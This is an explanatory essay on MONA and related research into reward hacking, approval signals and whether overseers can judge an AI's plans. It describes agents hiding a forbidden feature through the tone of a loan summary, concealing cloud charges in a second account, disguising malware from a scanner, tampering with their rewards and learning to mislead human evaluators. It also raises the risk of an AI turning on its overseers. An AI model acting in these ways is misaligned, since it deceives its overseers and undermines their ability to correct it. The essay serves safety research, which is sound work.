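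The loan task doesn't show a similar gain. The ordinary RL agents predicted the labels more accurately than the MONA agents, which followed the rule and were less accurate as a result. Farquhar and colleagues prefer MONA's 70% result because it is fairer, but a lender who only wanted to predict the labels would prefer ordinary RL.

Lindner acknowledged to Filan that the team had studied situations where MONA improves performance, because the measured reward was faulty in all of them. He thinks MONA could plausibly also improve the performance of ordinary AI systems in the near term. Its effect on training costs is unclear. MONA saves some computation because it doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier steps, but collecting approval is expensive. In some experiments, MONA agents found good first steps more easily and then explored from there, which could reduce how much data they need.

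Training on approval can also let an agent outperform its overseer, because the agent can try several actions and learn the one the overseer rates highest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer writes thorough tests for 60% of problems, and that when only one of two sets of tests is thorough, she picks it 90% of the time. An agent that imitates her perfectly also writes thorough tests for 60% of problems. An agent that makes two such attempts and keeps the one she prefers gets about 79%. Both attempts are thorough 36% of the time, and exactly one is thorough 48% of the time, in which case she picks it 90% of the time.

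Lindner told Filan that MONA might not match what outcome-based RL could achieve with luck or a well-specified reward. He still expects it to reach a significantly superhuman level, perhaps enough to automate research on AI alignment, with much less risk.

### Move 37 and the loss of surprising strategies

An overseer can approve only what looks useful to them, so MONA may fail to teach an agent excellent strategies that look pointless or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA would find it difficult or impossible to produce a move like AlphaGo's Move 37. In Go, missing such a move would be purely a loss, because a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward is faulty, an equally strange action could be a brilliant idea or a hack, and the overseer may have no way to tell which.

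Filan doubts that the move was beyond human judgement, noting that Lee Sedol studied it seriously instead of treating it as a blunder. Modern Go programs also rate it as the correct move, which they don't do for all of AlphaGo's unusual choices. Filan thinks a strong amateur would have scored it low, but a top professional at the time might have scored it high. On this view, how much MONA loses depends heavily on who approves the moves. Lindner added that a team of experts could debate each move before scoring it.

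Looking ahead ten moves, in a game of about 200, is often enough even for the openings that Filan considers a better example. An overseer with some help looking ahead might therefore approve many strategies they would reject at first sight.

Filan proposed an experiment to measure how much performance MONA gives up compared with ordinary RL. Researchers would take a Go program about as good as a 5-dan amateur, who is a strong player but well below professional level. They would train a new agent with MONA, using the program's estimate of each position as the approval reward. The new agent's strength would show how far MONA can surpass its overseer. Because winning is well defined in Go, researchers could attribute any shortfall against an ordinary RL agent to the method and not to a faulty reward. Filan also suggested a version in which the amateur-level program looks a few moves ahead before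 scoring. Lindner liked the proposal but didn't think DeepMind should retrain AlphaGo this way. He pointed out that others could feasibly run the experiment with open-source versions.

### Byrnes on the safety case and its cost

Steven Byrnes expects a much greater loss of capability than Lindner does. His 2023 analysis is about Karnofsky's version of the idea, in which an AI thinks in isolation and auditors judge a sample of its proposed steps before anyone carries them out.

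According to Byrnes, the safety case rests mainly on never training the AI on the consequences of its actions in the world. If an AI tried a little manipulation, got a better result and escaped notice, outcome-based training would reinforce the manipulation, and over time the AI could become bolder and better at it. An AI that is isolated from people and the internet during each training period has no opportunity to begin this process. Byrnes accepts that the restriction solves this particular problem.

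Byrnes doesn't think this approach solves a harder problem, in which an AI behaves well throughout training and then turns on its overseers without warning. He expects that long periods of private thinking would still train the AI to plan, invent strategies and predict its auditors, and that it would also develop preferences about the distant future. Auditors score a step partly by the future they expect it to bring, and their expectations are often right, so an AI that cares about the future will often propose steps that score well. Training would then reinforce that concern, even though it rewards only one step at a time. In an unfamiliar situation, the AI's preferences and the auditors' wishes could differ, and the auditors might correct the AI too late. Karnofsky agreed that this could happen but thought it noticeably less likely than trouble from training on outcomes. The coding and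 loan experiments don't help decide between these views, because they tested whether training teaches a hack, not what goals a capable model might form.

Byrnes's stronger objection is that such an AI may be unable to do anything significant. In one of his examples, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be the right question, but an auditor can't know that without understanding the design in depth. Confirming that the question is reasonable isn't enough, because training gives the AI no reason to care whether the project succeeds. The auditor has to be able to pick the one useful proposal from perhaps a million that look much like it. Byrnes thinks this could mean redoing a large part of the project for every audit.

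Gathering information raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the AI asks to buy a laser-safety standard for $225 because it isn't sure how to calculate a legal limit. The auditor can't see whether the AI is really unsure. Training will favour requests that look informative to the auditor, which may differ from those that would clear up the AI's confusion.

Neither language-model experiment tests these objections, because neither overseer had to judge a step that made sense only in light of weeks of earlier work. The rater in the coding task needed only a short problem and ten tests, and the monitor in the loan task needed only a summary. Byrnes assumes that advanced AI will learn mainly through a form of RL that he compares to learning in the human brain, and he says that his argument might not apply to language models. For the AI systems of 2023, he thought the method might not reduce capability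 at all, and might even increase it. A model that already has sensible habits from earlier training needs less guidance from its overseer. The loan agent wrote usable summaries even though its first-step reward gave it no incentive to, which is a small reason to expect a smaller loss of capability with language models.

### Advice for 2025 and the missing tests on long tasks

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the AI systems of 2025. They thought those agents were too weak, and the stakes of their use too low, to justify giving up performance. They recommended that developers instead increase monitoring for reward hacking and change the reward whenever they found a hack.

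Farquhar and colleagues also describe how this approach could fail. An agent that learns to make money through a computer might discover ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. A basic scanner of outgoing code would probably catch it. But if developers then trained the agent against the scanner with ordinary RL, it might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner no longer recognised it. Under MONA, the agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressed code wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore made an exception to their general advice for cases where developers can't accept even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to find them all. The general advice assumed that developers could detect and fix reward hacks before they caused catastrophic harm, and developers would have to check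 that assumption again for later systems.

Training useful agents on long tasks with MONA could settle much of the uncertainty about how much the method reduces capability, but no published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The original team had hoped to do so, and Lindner told Filan that the project began with much more complex coding tasks and multi-agent settings. The language models available then rarely tried sensible strategies in these settings, so RL of any kind had little to reinforce. He expected the work to be much easier by 2025 because models and training methods had improved.

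Lindner also accepted that nobody who wanted a better coding agent would train it the way his team did. He suggested that researchers start from a task for which they want the best possible agent, then work out how to apply MONA to it, including finding a workable form of approval. He was also interested in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Developers often reward only the final answer, so a model could learn to write strange or misleading reasoning that helps it score well. If they also rewarded reasoning that looks good, the model might learn to hide the problem, much as the ordinary RL agents did in the loan task.

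## Building the approval signal

MONA depends on an approval reward, so designers have to choose who provides it and what that judge may look at. These choices matter as much as the short horizon, because the wrong kind of approval can bring back the hacks that the short horizon removed.

### Who judges and what they may see

Farquhar and colleagues allow the approval signal to come from almost any judge. A person can score each step or choose the better of two. A reward model, a network trained to predict these judgements, can score far more steps than a person could. Programmers can write a scoring rule by hand, or a language model can check each step against a list of written principles. Judging can also be slow, because training can use stored records of the agent's work. A research team could spend weeks deciding whether one step was a good idea.

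The main restriction, which follows from the causal diagram, is that the judge shouldn't score a step by anything later than its immediate result. This rules out several automatic scoring methods. In mathematics, for instance, developers can continue a half-finished solution many times and score its latest step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. This saves human labour, but it scores the step by later outcomes.

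A person can break the same rule by watching a recording of the whole job before scoring each step. For example, a manager might see a steep fall in the reported cloud bill and decide that every step towards it must have been good. Her scores would then pass credit for the last step back to the earlier ones, which MONA stops the algorithm from doing.

Outcome dependence is how much an approval reward reflects the results of the agent's action. Farquhar and colleagues expect more outcome dependence to raise measured reward and reduce safety, because the agent can then learn strategies that people don't understand.

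### Six constructions

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to build the approval signal, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The short names in this table are for convenience.

| Construction | Where the approval comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Own-plan prediction | The overseer imagines finishing the task personally after this step | Steps that only the agent could make use of get no credit |
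| Usefulness prediction | The overseer judges how useful the step is if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | The overseer may misjudge the step |
| Delegated prediction | A stronger predictor, such as a research team, makes one of these judgements | The predictor may forecast a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Own-plan simulation | The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
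| Agent simulation | The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer scores the consequences | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| Replay | The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer repeats the calculations of ordinary RL | Every hack that pays under ordinary RL pays here too |

Farquhar and colleagues think own-plan prediction is probably too cautious, because it requires an overseer who could complete the whole task. They expect usefulness prediction to be right in many cases, and they classify the approval in their coding and loan experiments as this type. Agent simulation gives up most of the benefit of MONA, and replay gives up all of it. Agent simulation still removes hacks that rely on details missing from the simulator, but designers could get the same protection from ordinary RL inside the simulator.

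The exact approval in Camera Dropbox resembles own-plan simulation, but a policy that never completes the hack takes the overseer's place. A human overseer who finishes a task in a simulator might be less reliable.

### The cloud bill under three constructions

Suppose the agent has just finished the bill-tracking report, which is step 1 of the cloud-bill job, and an engineer has to approve it.

With own-plan prediction, she asks how she would cut the bill if she had this report. She would switch off idle servers, move old files and set up smaller machines, all in the main account. The narrow report covers only that account, so if she did the job herself, it would show the same saving as a complete report. She has no reason to score it higher, and she marks it down slightly because it looks odd. But she would also undervalue some good work. If the agent's report logged memory use every second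 because the agent knew a way to fit several workloads onto one machine that she didn't, she would give the log no credit because she would never use it. With usefulness prediction, she could approve the log once she understood what the agent might do with it.

With own-plan simulation, the company copies its cloud accounts into a test system, and the engineer finishes the job there. The saving shown in the report at the end becomes the approval for step 1. Suppose the engineer achieves a 10% saving with the complete report. She is unlikely to think of moving machines to a second account on her own, but the narrow report might come with a note recommending this to keep the records tidy. If she follows the note one time in five, and the reported saving is 60% when she does and 10% otherwise, the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20%. The narrow report therefore gets twice the approval of the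 complete one, although the engineer usually ignores the note and never means to hide anything.

With replay, the company waits until the agent has finished, then adds the later score to the score for step 1. The algorithm still trains each step separately, but the totals are the same as under ordinary RL, so the agent learns to write the narrow report.

A company that approves whole plans can similarly choose between two ways to score them. It can have an overseer read the five lines and predict how well the plan will work, or it can run the plan in the test system and score what the report shows. With the second method, the two-account trick will score very well.

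### How a frozen model brought the hack back

Farquhar and colleagues tested a form of simulated approval in the loan task, where the agent first summarises an application and the designers want decisions that ignore nationality. They gave each summary to a frozen model, whose weights didn't change during training, and it accepted or rejected the application. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

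This arrangement stops the agent from coordinating with its future self, because another model makes the decision that counts, but the hack still returned. The agent quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. When the researchers again changed only the nationality, the loan decisions changed too.

An example from the ordinary RL experiment shows how subtle the wording can be. A Welsh and an English applicant, both teachers, each earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, leaving $355. The summary for the Welsh applicant described the debt-to-income ratio as very low and teaching as a stable profession. The summary for the English applicant included a warning that the margin was extremely low and a recommendation to check the employment history. Neither summary mentioned nationality.

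The agent can influence the frozen model through tone without any prior agreement, because a gloomy summary makes most readers more inclined to reject. A private code would be useless, since a frozen model can't learn one. To find the right tone, the agent only has to try different wordings and repeat the ones that earn approval. If the right tone led the frozen model to match the label 90% of the time, the average reward would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, twice the limit for decisions that ignore nationality, so training would favour that tone.

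In the causal diagram for this set-up, a path runs from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval, so the agent has an incentive to control that decision. Farquhar and colleagues plot the effect but don't state its size in the text, and they tested it in only one task. The same explanation would apply to a human loan officer influenced by the wording, much like the engineer who sometimes follows the note.

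### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Farquhar and colleagues relate the frozen-model method to an earlier proposal called decoupled approval. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) address actions that corrupt their own feedback, such as altering the program that records the agent's scores. In the simplest approval training, the agent acts and the overseer scores that action. Under decoupled approval, the agent picks two actions separately, carries out one, and asks the overseer to score the other.

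An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves a score of 0.6, or tamper, which deserves 0.2 but adds 0.5 to whatever score the program records in that round. If the overseer scores the action that the agent took, tampering gets 0.7 and working gets 0.6. Now suppose the agent instead asks the overseer to score a separately chosen action, and that it tampers in half of all rounds. Tampering then adds an average of 0.25 to the scores of both actions. Working gets 0.85 and tampering gets 0.45, so working keeps the 0.4 lead it deserves.

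The calculation assumes that the agent chooses the two actions independently and that tampering raises all scores equally. If tampering raised only the scores for questions about tampering, the bonus wouldn't cancel out. Farquhar and colleagues also say that decoupled approval needs stronger assumptions than MONA.

In their experiments, Uesato and colleagues took the approval scores from a network trained in a version of the task where the agent couldn't tamper with its reward. In a real task, people would provide the scores. One comparison agent optimised the same approval one step at a time but always asked about the action it had just taken. The researchers included it to test whether short-sighted training alone prevents tampering or whether the decoupling matters too. Another comparison agent used ordinary RL with a penalty from a tampering detector trained on labelled examples.

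MONA has the same weakness as the agent that asks about its own latest action, because the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current step. Designers could try combining the two methods, but then the overseer couldn't look at the immediate result of an action that the agent never carried out.

### Foresight against hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show evaluators a simulation of what happens after an AI consultant gives advice, before asking them to rate it. The consultants they study are trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of replies as the reward. People usually give these ratings straight away, before they know whether the advice was any good. For example, if a chatbot wrongly told a shopper that a laptop had the port she needed, she would rate the answer highly at the time but poorly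 once the laptop arrived.

They report that, in simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on this hindsight feedback made the advice significantly more useful than training on immediate ratings did, while users remained highly satisfied. They also found some evidence that the improvement carried over from one task to another. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss important causes and effects when a process has many stages.

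Farquhar and colleagues see this as a remedy for sycophancy, a single-step hack, but object that hindsight encourages multi-step hacks. They cite the frozen-model experiment as an example. They would withhold outcomes from overseers and address sycophancy through scalable oversight, which covers tools and AI assistance that help people judge difficult work. They expect this combination to be safer for future superhuman models.

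The cloud-bill plan shows how simulating a plan's results can either help or mislead an overseer. If the agent plans to delete the backups instead of moving them, the overseer might not notice beforehand, but simulating a month in which someone needs a backup would expose the mistake. If the agent plans to hide charges in a second account, the same simulation would produce an excellent report that makes the plan look better than it is. The company could instead show the overseer the simulated invoices for every account, but it would first have to suspect the report.

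Hindsight therefore helps most when the overseer sees consequences that the agent can't distort. The two studies don't settle which approach is better overall, since they tested different failures. Liang and colleagues compared hindsight with ordinary immediate feedback, so their result doesn't show how well an overseer with good assistance would do without seeing outcomes.

### Foreseeing the reward but not the hack

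Even when overseers never see a step's real outcome, they often judge the step by imagining what it will lead to and deciding whether they like the result. If they misjudge that result, they will reward the first step of a bad plan. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who also worked on decoupled approval, made this objection in a 2020 essay, *Arguments against myopic training*, and Filan put it to Lindner. In the example as Filan remembered it, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book that will be propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer imagines the finished book and approves the paragraph, either because the propaganda persuades her or because she doesn't recognise it and expects the book to sell.

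Lindner agreed that the best policy under MONA's objective could include a hack of this kind, but replied that training is much less likely to discover it, because training moves a model gradually towards whatever earns more approval than its current behaviour. He thought the objection assumed a model that already plans far ahead and wants to trick its overseer.

Filan was less sure, and made up a story, which he admitted was unrealistic, in which gradual changes are enough. An AI produces chemicals for an overseer to evaluate, and by chance one of them would make him slightly woozy. The overseer foresees that he will feel good and approve of it, takes this as a sign of success, and approves it now. Training then favours slightly more intoxicating chemicals. Lindner did not argue against the story. He said that a future reward was leaking into the present approval, and that the important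 question was how often this would happen.

Filan then worked out when the leak is dangerous:

| What the overseer foresees | Approval for the preparatory step |
|---|---|
| Neither the high reward nor the hack | Low, because the step looks pointless |
| Both the high reward and the hack behind it | Low, because the overseer objects to the hack |
| The high reward but not the hack | High |

In the cloud-bill job, an engineer who could predict that the narrow report would lead to a spectacular result, but not why, would give it the highest score. Better forecasting can therefore make oversight less safe if it helps the overseer predict the result but not how the agent will achieve it.

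Lindner thinks this combination is rare, because he finds it hard to imagine someone who predicts the future very well and still misses the bad path. He accepted that a prediction market, where traders bet on an outcome and the price serves as a forecast, could be an exception. Farquhar and colleagues describe how such a market could fail in the loan task. Traders might notice the hidden nationality in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would see only the price and approve the summary without learning about the hack.

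Filan suggested another exception, in which the AI hands a goal to something else that will pursue it, such as a program, a company or another person. The overseer may correctly expect the goal to be met without foreseeing how. Designers could forbid the AI from creating such "optimisers", but Filan doubted that anyone could apply the rule, since even talking with friends in a sense creates one. Lindner called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and said he didn't think the team had a general answer.

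Lindner thinks a simulated future offers some protection, because people would be more suspicious when watching a simulation in which they take a chemical and then approve of it than they would be after actually taking it. Filan replied that the same suspicion could make them reject a good but unusual business plan.

No experiment has measured how often overseers foresee a reward without foreseeing what will cause it. The closest evidence is the frozen-model result, which somewhat supports Filan's concern. In that case, the approval reflected a high reward but not how the agent had obtained it, and the agent quickly learned the hack during training. Lindner's reply is more convincing when the overseer judges each step by reasons she understands.

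### Learning the approval from examples

People can't score every step of a long training run, so a practical system would probably need a model that predicts their approval. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, replaced the exact approval in the gridworld with learned approval. Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves. One estimates the probability that a move belongs to intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it belongs to a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second. In some versions, Heath also calibrated the classifiers by adjusting their probabilities to match how often each behaviour occurs.

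| Training method | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original MONA team released, so they confirm what the data contain but don't independently repeat the training. Only the last row is a new result. Its agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it failed to do the job about 88% of the time.

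The small training budget probably explains much of this failure. The original runs had about a million steps, and this one had 1,536. If each step is one move in the grid, the agent had time for only about 30 full-length attempts. Heath's other learned-approval runs had between 768 and 3,072 steps and mostly used a single trial for each setting. If an agent with so little practice doesn't hack, the reason may simply be that it hasn't learned to do anything.

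Heath makes the same point and says that longer training might restore the agent's ability or bring back the hack. Running ordinary RL for 1,536 steps would be a useful comparison. If an agent trained that way didn't hack either, the zero in the last row wouldn't be evidence for or against learned approval.

The choice of classifiers also limits what the experiment can show about real overseers. One classifier had learned to recognise the hack from examples, so somebody must have already known about it. MONA is attractive mainly because it can work when the overseer doesn't know what the hack looks like. A more demanding test would train the approval model only on judgements of which moves look useful, and run for as long as the original experiments.

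### How well automated judges rank agents' work

Developers of language-model agents could use another language model as the judge. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which tests how reliable such judges are on 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including the agent's messages, the tools it used and the results they returned. Both trajectories in a pair handle the same request with the same tools, and the judge must pick the better one, so guessing would be right half the time.

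Wang and colleagues used three language models to score each trajectory and establish the correct answers, then used a separate model check to remove pairs with an unclear winner. Two people compared a sample of pairs and agreed well with each other. The researchers deliberately included bad trajectories that look good. They made some of these by slightly changing a strong attempt, such as by having it ignore a request that the user had updated.

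The best of the 21 judges, Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96% accuracy across seven categories and also scored highest on hard planning tasks with several rounds of conversation, at 68.77%. GPT-5 was best at recognising proper refusals of harmful requests, at 84.80%, but scored only 45.82% on the hard planning tasks. The hard planning category has only 73 pairs, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance. Accuracy dropped sharply on inputs above about 32,000 tokens, where several judges did worse than guessing.

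For training, the kinds of mistakes a judge makes matter more than its average accuracy. If the mistakes were random, 70% accuracy would still push an agent in the right direction most of the time. But Wang and colleagues found consistent biases. Judges tended to prefer agents that made unnecessary tool calls over those that answered directly. When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often rewarded agents for completing the original one. They also gave agents credit for repeating a failed command without fixing it. An agent trained on such judgements could learn to make pointless tool calls, and MONA wouldn't prevent this, because such a call can earn extra approval within a single step.

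The judges saw complete attempts with their results, so these scores measure judgement in hindsight and don't directly measure how well a model can approve plans. A judge that reads a plan beforehand has less evidence but also much less text to read, and could do better or worse. The tested models all date from 2025 or earlier, so developers would need to repeat the test with the judge they intend to use. For approval rewards, they should also cut off each record just after the step in question and check whether the judge can still pick the better option.

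## Asking for an explanation with the plan

An engineer who can't see the point of a step will score it low, even if it's a good step. An obvious remedy is to have the agent explain its plan. Approval training already pushes an agent towards plans that its overseer understands, because a plan gets no extra reward for value she can't see. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts understand to the area under a spotlight. MONA keeps the agent inside that area, and better tools for overseers widen it.

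Approval training can make it easier to explain why a plan would be useful, but it does much less to reveal why the agent chose that plan. The overseer scores the text the agent submits, so the same text gets the same score whatever process produced it.

### Following a plan, believing it and knowing its cause

People call a plan explainable when they can follow it, find its justification convincing, or know what caused the agent to choose it. A plan can have any one of these properties without the others, so each needs its own test.

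A person can follow a plan if she can work out what will happen and would notice a mistake. To test this with the cloud-bill plan, a company could show it to an engineer who hasn't worked on the job, then ask which account will pay for the machines after step 4 and which charges the report in step 1 will include. The engineer couldn't tell from the plan's five lines, and this is the gap that would let the agent hide charges. The company should also mix in versions with planted faults, because an engineer who accepts every version hasn't understood the plan. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) uses a similar standard for legibility, under which people accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones that look similar.

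A justification is convincing if it makes people more willing to approve. The company could test this with an honest version of the plan and the two-account version, showing some engineers the plan alone and others the plan with the agent's justification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the justification raises approval of the honest plan from 70% to 85% and approval of the two-account plan from 40% to 70%. The gap between the two has shrunk from 30 points to 15, so the justification has made the engineers worse at telling the plans apart.

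An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the choice. Suppose the agent says it opened a second account to keep the records tidy. The company could run the job many times, telling the agent in half the runs that its saving will be calculated from the main account's report, and in the other half that it will be calculated from the invoices for every account. If the agent opens a second account mainly in the first condition, the reported saving influenced its choice and the explanation omitted this. A negative result would prove less, because the test can only detect causes that someone thought to vary, and a habit from training might persist in both conditions.

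Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability. Legibility lets people check a solution regardless of how the model found it, while explainability is about the model's reasoning, right or wrong. They consider correctness more important than understanding when the stakes are high. This makes sense for arithmetic, where the solution is written out in full. But a plan leaves many details for the agent to fill in later, and knowing the agent's real reasons helps people predict how it will do so.

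### Fitting the plan to the person or correcting the person

Researchers in human-aware planning study planners that account for what people believe about a task. When a person's beliefs are wrong or out of date, the best plan may look strange to her. The planner can choose an explicable plan, one close to what she expects, even if it is worse. Or it can keep the better plan and correct her beliefs until the plan makes sense to her, which researchers call model reconciliation.

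Suppose the engineer thinks the company's old files need fast storage because auditors read them every week, but the auditors stopped last year. The agent can leave the files where they are, as she expects, and waste money, or it can propose moving them and tell her the auditors have stopped.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combined the two options in one calculation. The cost of explaining is the number of corrections that the person needs. The cost of being explicable is how much more the chosen plan costs than the best one. The planner minimises:

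number of corrections + α × (cost of chosen plan − cost of best plan)

After the corrections, the chosen plan must also look to the person like the best one available. The designer sets α (alpha), the weight given to wasted effort relative to the length of the explanation.

In the researchers' rescue-robot task, a commander directs a robot through a damaged building using a map from before the disaster. On average, the robot's best plan cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to the map. A compromise plan cost 8.5 and needed one correction, and the plan the commander would expect cost 16 and needed none. These averages come from different sets of maps, so combining them is only an illustration.

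| | Best plan | Compromise | Expected plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Extra cost | 0 | 3 | 10.5 |
| Total if α = 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 | **1.05** |
| Total if α = 0.3 | 2.5 | **1.9** | 3.15 |
| Total if α = 1 | **2.5** | 4 | 10.5 |

The lowest total in each row is in bold. The choice changes from the expected plan to the compromise when α is about 0.13, and from the compromise to the best plan when α is 0.5.

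Even the most explicable plan sometimes has to come with a correction. In one demonstration, rubble had blocked the commander's preferred route. With a low α, the robot reported that one blockage, then cleared a different passage and took a route close to the expected one. With a high α, it took a shortcut through collapsed walls and reported three changes to the map.

Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the effort it takes a person to understand a correction or an unfamiliar plan. It also assumes that the planner has an accurate model of the person's beliefs and that the person can plan as well as the planner. In a study with 27 participants, people asked for explanations less often when the plan was the one they should have expected, but they still asked for one about a third of the time.

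More importantly, this planner, unlike an agent trained on approval, can only change the person's beliefs to match its own description of the task. It may leave some of her mistakes uncorrected, but it can't invent a fact to make its plan look better. An agent trained on approval could tell the engineer that the auditors had stopped reading the files when they hadn't, and if she believed it, the agent would get the same reward as for a true correction.

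*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) tested another explanation with this kind of restriction. The planner chose a robot's route through a building by weighing travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. To explain its choice, it calculated alternatives that did better on one of these, then stated what each would gain and lose. For example, it might reject a route that was five minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions was 0.4 higher.

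Each participant received a set of priorities, as dollar costs, and judged whether the robot's route was the best one for those priorities. Everyone saw the route and its estimated consequences, and about half also saw the rejected alternatives. Across 99 participants, the explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this doesn't mean that people were right 3.8 times as often. The fitted coefficients imply these approximate chances for a typical participant and question:

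| Robot's priorities | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

Without an explanation, people did worse than chance when the robot had the wrong priorities, and they were about as confident as when it had the right ones. The explanations helped in both cases. They gave people figures for comparing the routes, and the planner had no opportunity to learn which figures would win approval.

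### Why MONA allows the agent to argue

Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it. This doesn't undermine the main purpose of MONA, because the overseer still scores the step without seeing its later results. The explanation can help the overseer approve some good plans it would otherwise reject, such as the detailed log of memory use in the earlier example.

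They also warn that explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely. The explanation becomes part of the action the rater judges, so the agent's remaining incentive to influence the rater applies to the explanation too.

In the cloud-bill example, the engineer gave the complete report 0.7 and the narrow one 0.6. Suppose the agent adds a note to the narrow report, saying that the report leaves out other accounts to avoid counting charges twice. If the note raises her score for that report to 0.75, MONA will favour it even though no later reward counts towards step 1.

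A note that added 0.15 to both reports' scores would leave their order unchanged. Arguments are dangerous when they help bad options more than good ones. MONA gives the agent no special reason to look for an argument for the narrow report, but it does reward whichever combination of report and argument the engineer likes most. A good enough excuse for the narrow report can therefore remove the engineer's doubts, which had protected the company.

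### Training for human acceptance

Experiments show how this can go wrong with real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested two small language models before and after training with standard methods. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers didn't ask either model to mislead anyone.

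For the reading questions, the researchers trained the model against reward models that predicted human judgements. One was based on judgements of this task and the other on general ratings of chatbots. For programming, the researchers watched how people checked programs and found that people usually wrote two or three simple tests. To imitate this, they based the training reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests available.

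The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, and the students could write tests and run the code. Nobody knew whether an answer came from before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
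|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they aren't due to a change in which questions it failed. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the results either.

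Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. It might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and many faulty programs passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead in a comparison run, the model improved at its task and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

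This closely parallels an agent that argues for its plan. A shorter optimisation horizon wouldn't have helped, because each answer was a single step. The time limits probably made the judges easier to mislead than a careful overseer would be, because a person can't check much of a passage of about 5,000 tokens in three minutes. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time, so we can't tell from the study how much a longer review would help.

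Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried to train directly for legibility, using school arithmetic problems with known answers. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but it also began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

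The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, they first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including solutions from provers in earlier rounds. They then trained the prover to write solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. Solutions that the verifier scored below average got a reward of −1. For the rest, the reward was the verifier's score if the solution suited the role, and minus that score if it didn't.

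Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. The researchers gave solutions to 75 people, excluded four who did no better than chance, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. People could check the final helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the prover was substantially more accurate than that model.

It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They graph it but don't state its size. They also think their method may exaggerate the loss, because the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn its work into a readable proof.

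Both roles relied on an answer key. In another version, the researchers removed the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. They stopped each round when fewer than a fifth of the prover's answers were correct. Accuracy took longer to fall that far in later rounds, and some larger verifiers became robust enough to last the whole run. But the researchers didn't have enough evidence that this version made solutions easier for people to check.

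Overseers who approve plans are closer to this second situation. Before the agent acts, nobody has an answer key showing whether a cloud-bill plan will work. A company could build a partial one from old plans whose faults it now understands, and use it to train a verifier. It is uncertain whether the verifier would recognise faults in new kinds of plans, since Kirchner and colleagues tested only one set of easy maths problems.

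### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Neither team tested whether a model's text gave its real reasons. Farquhar and colleagues came closer to such a test by swapping nationalities in the loan task. A reader of the English teacher's summary would naturally take her narrow margin and unchecked employment history as the reasons for a rejection, but the Welsh teacher got a favourable summary with the same margin and job.

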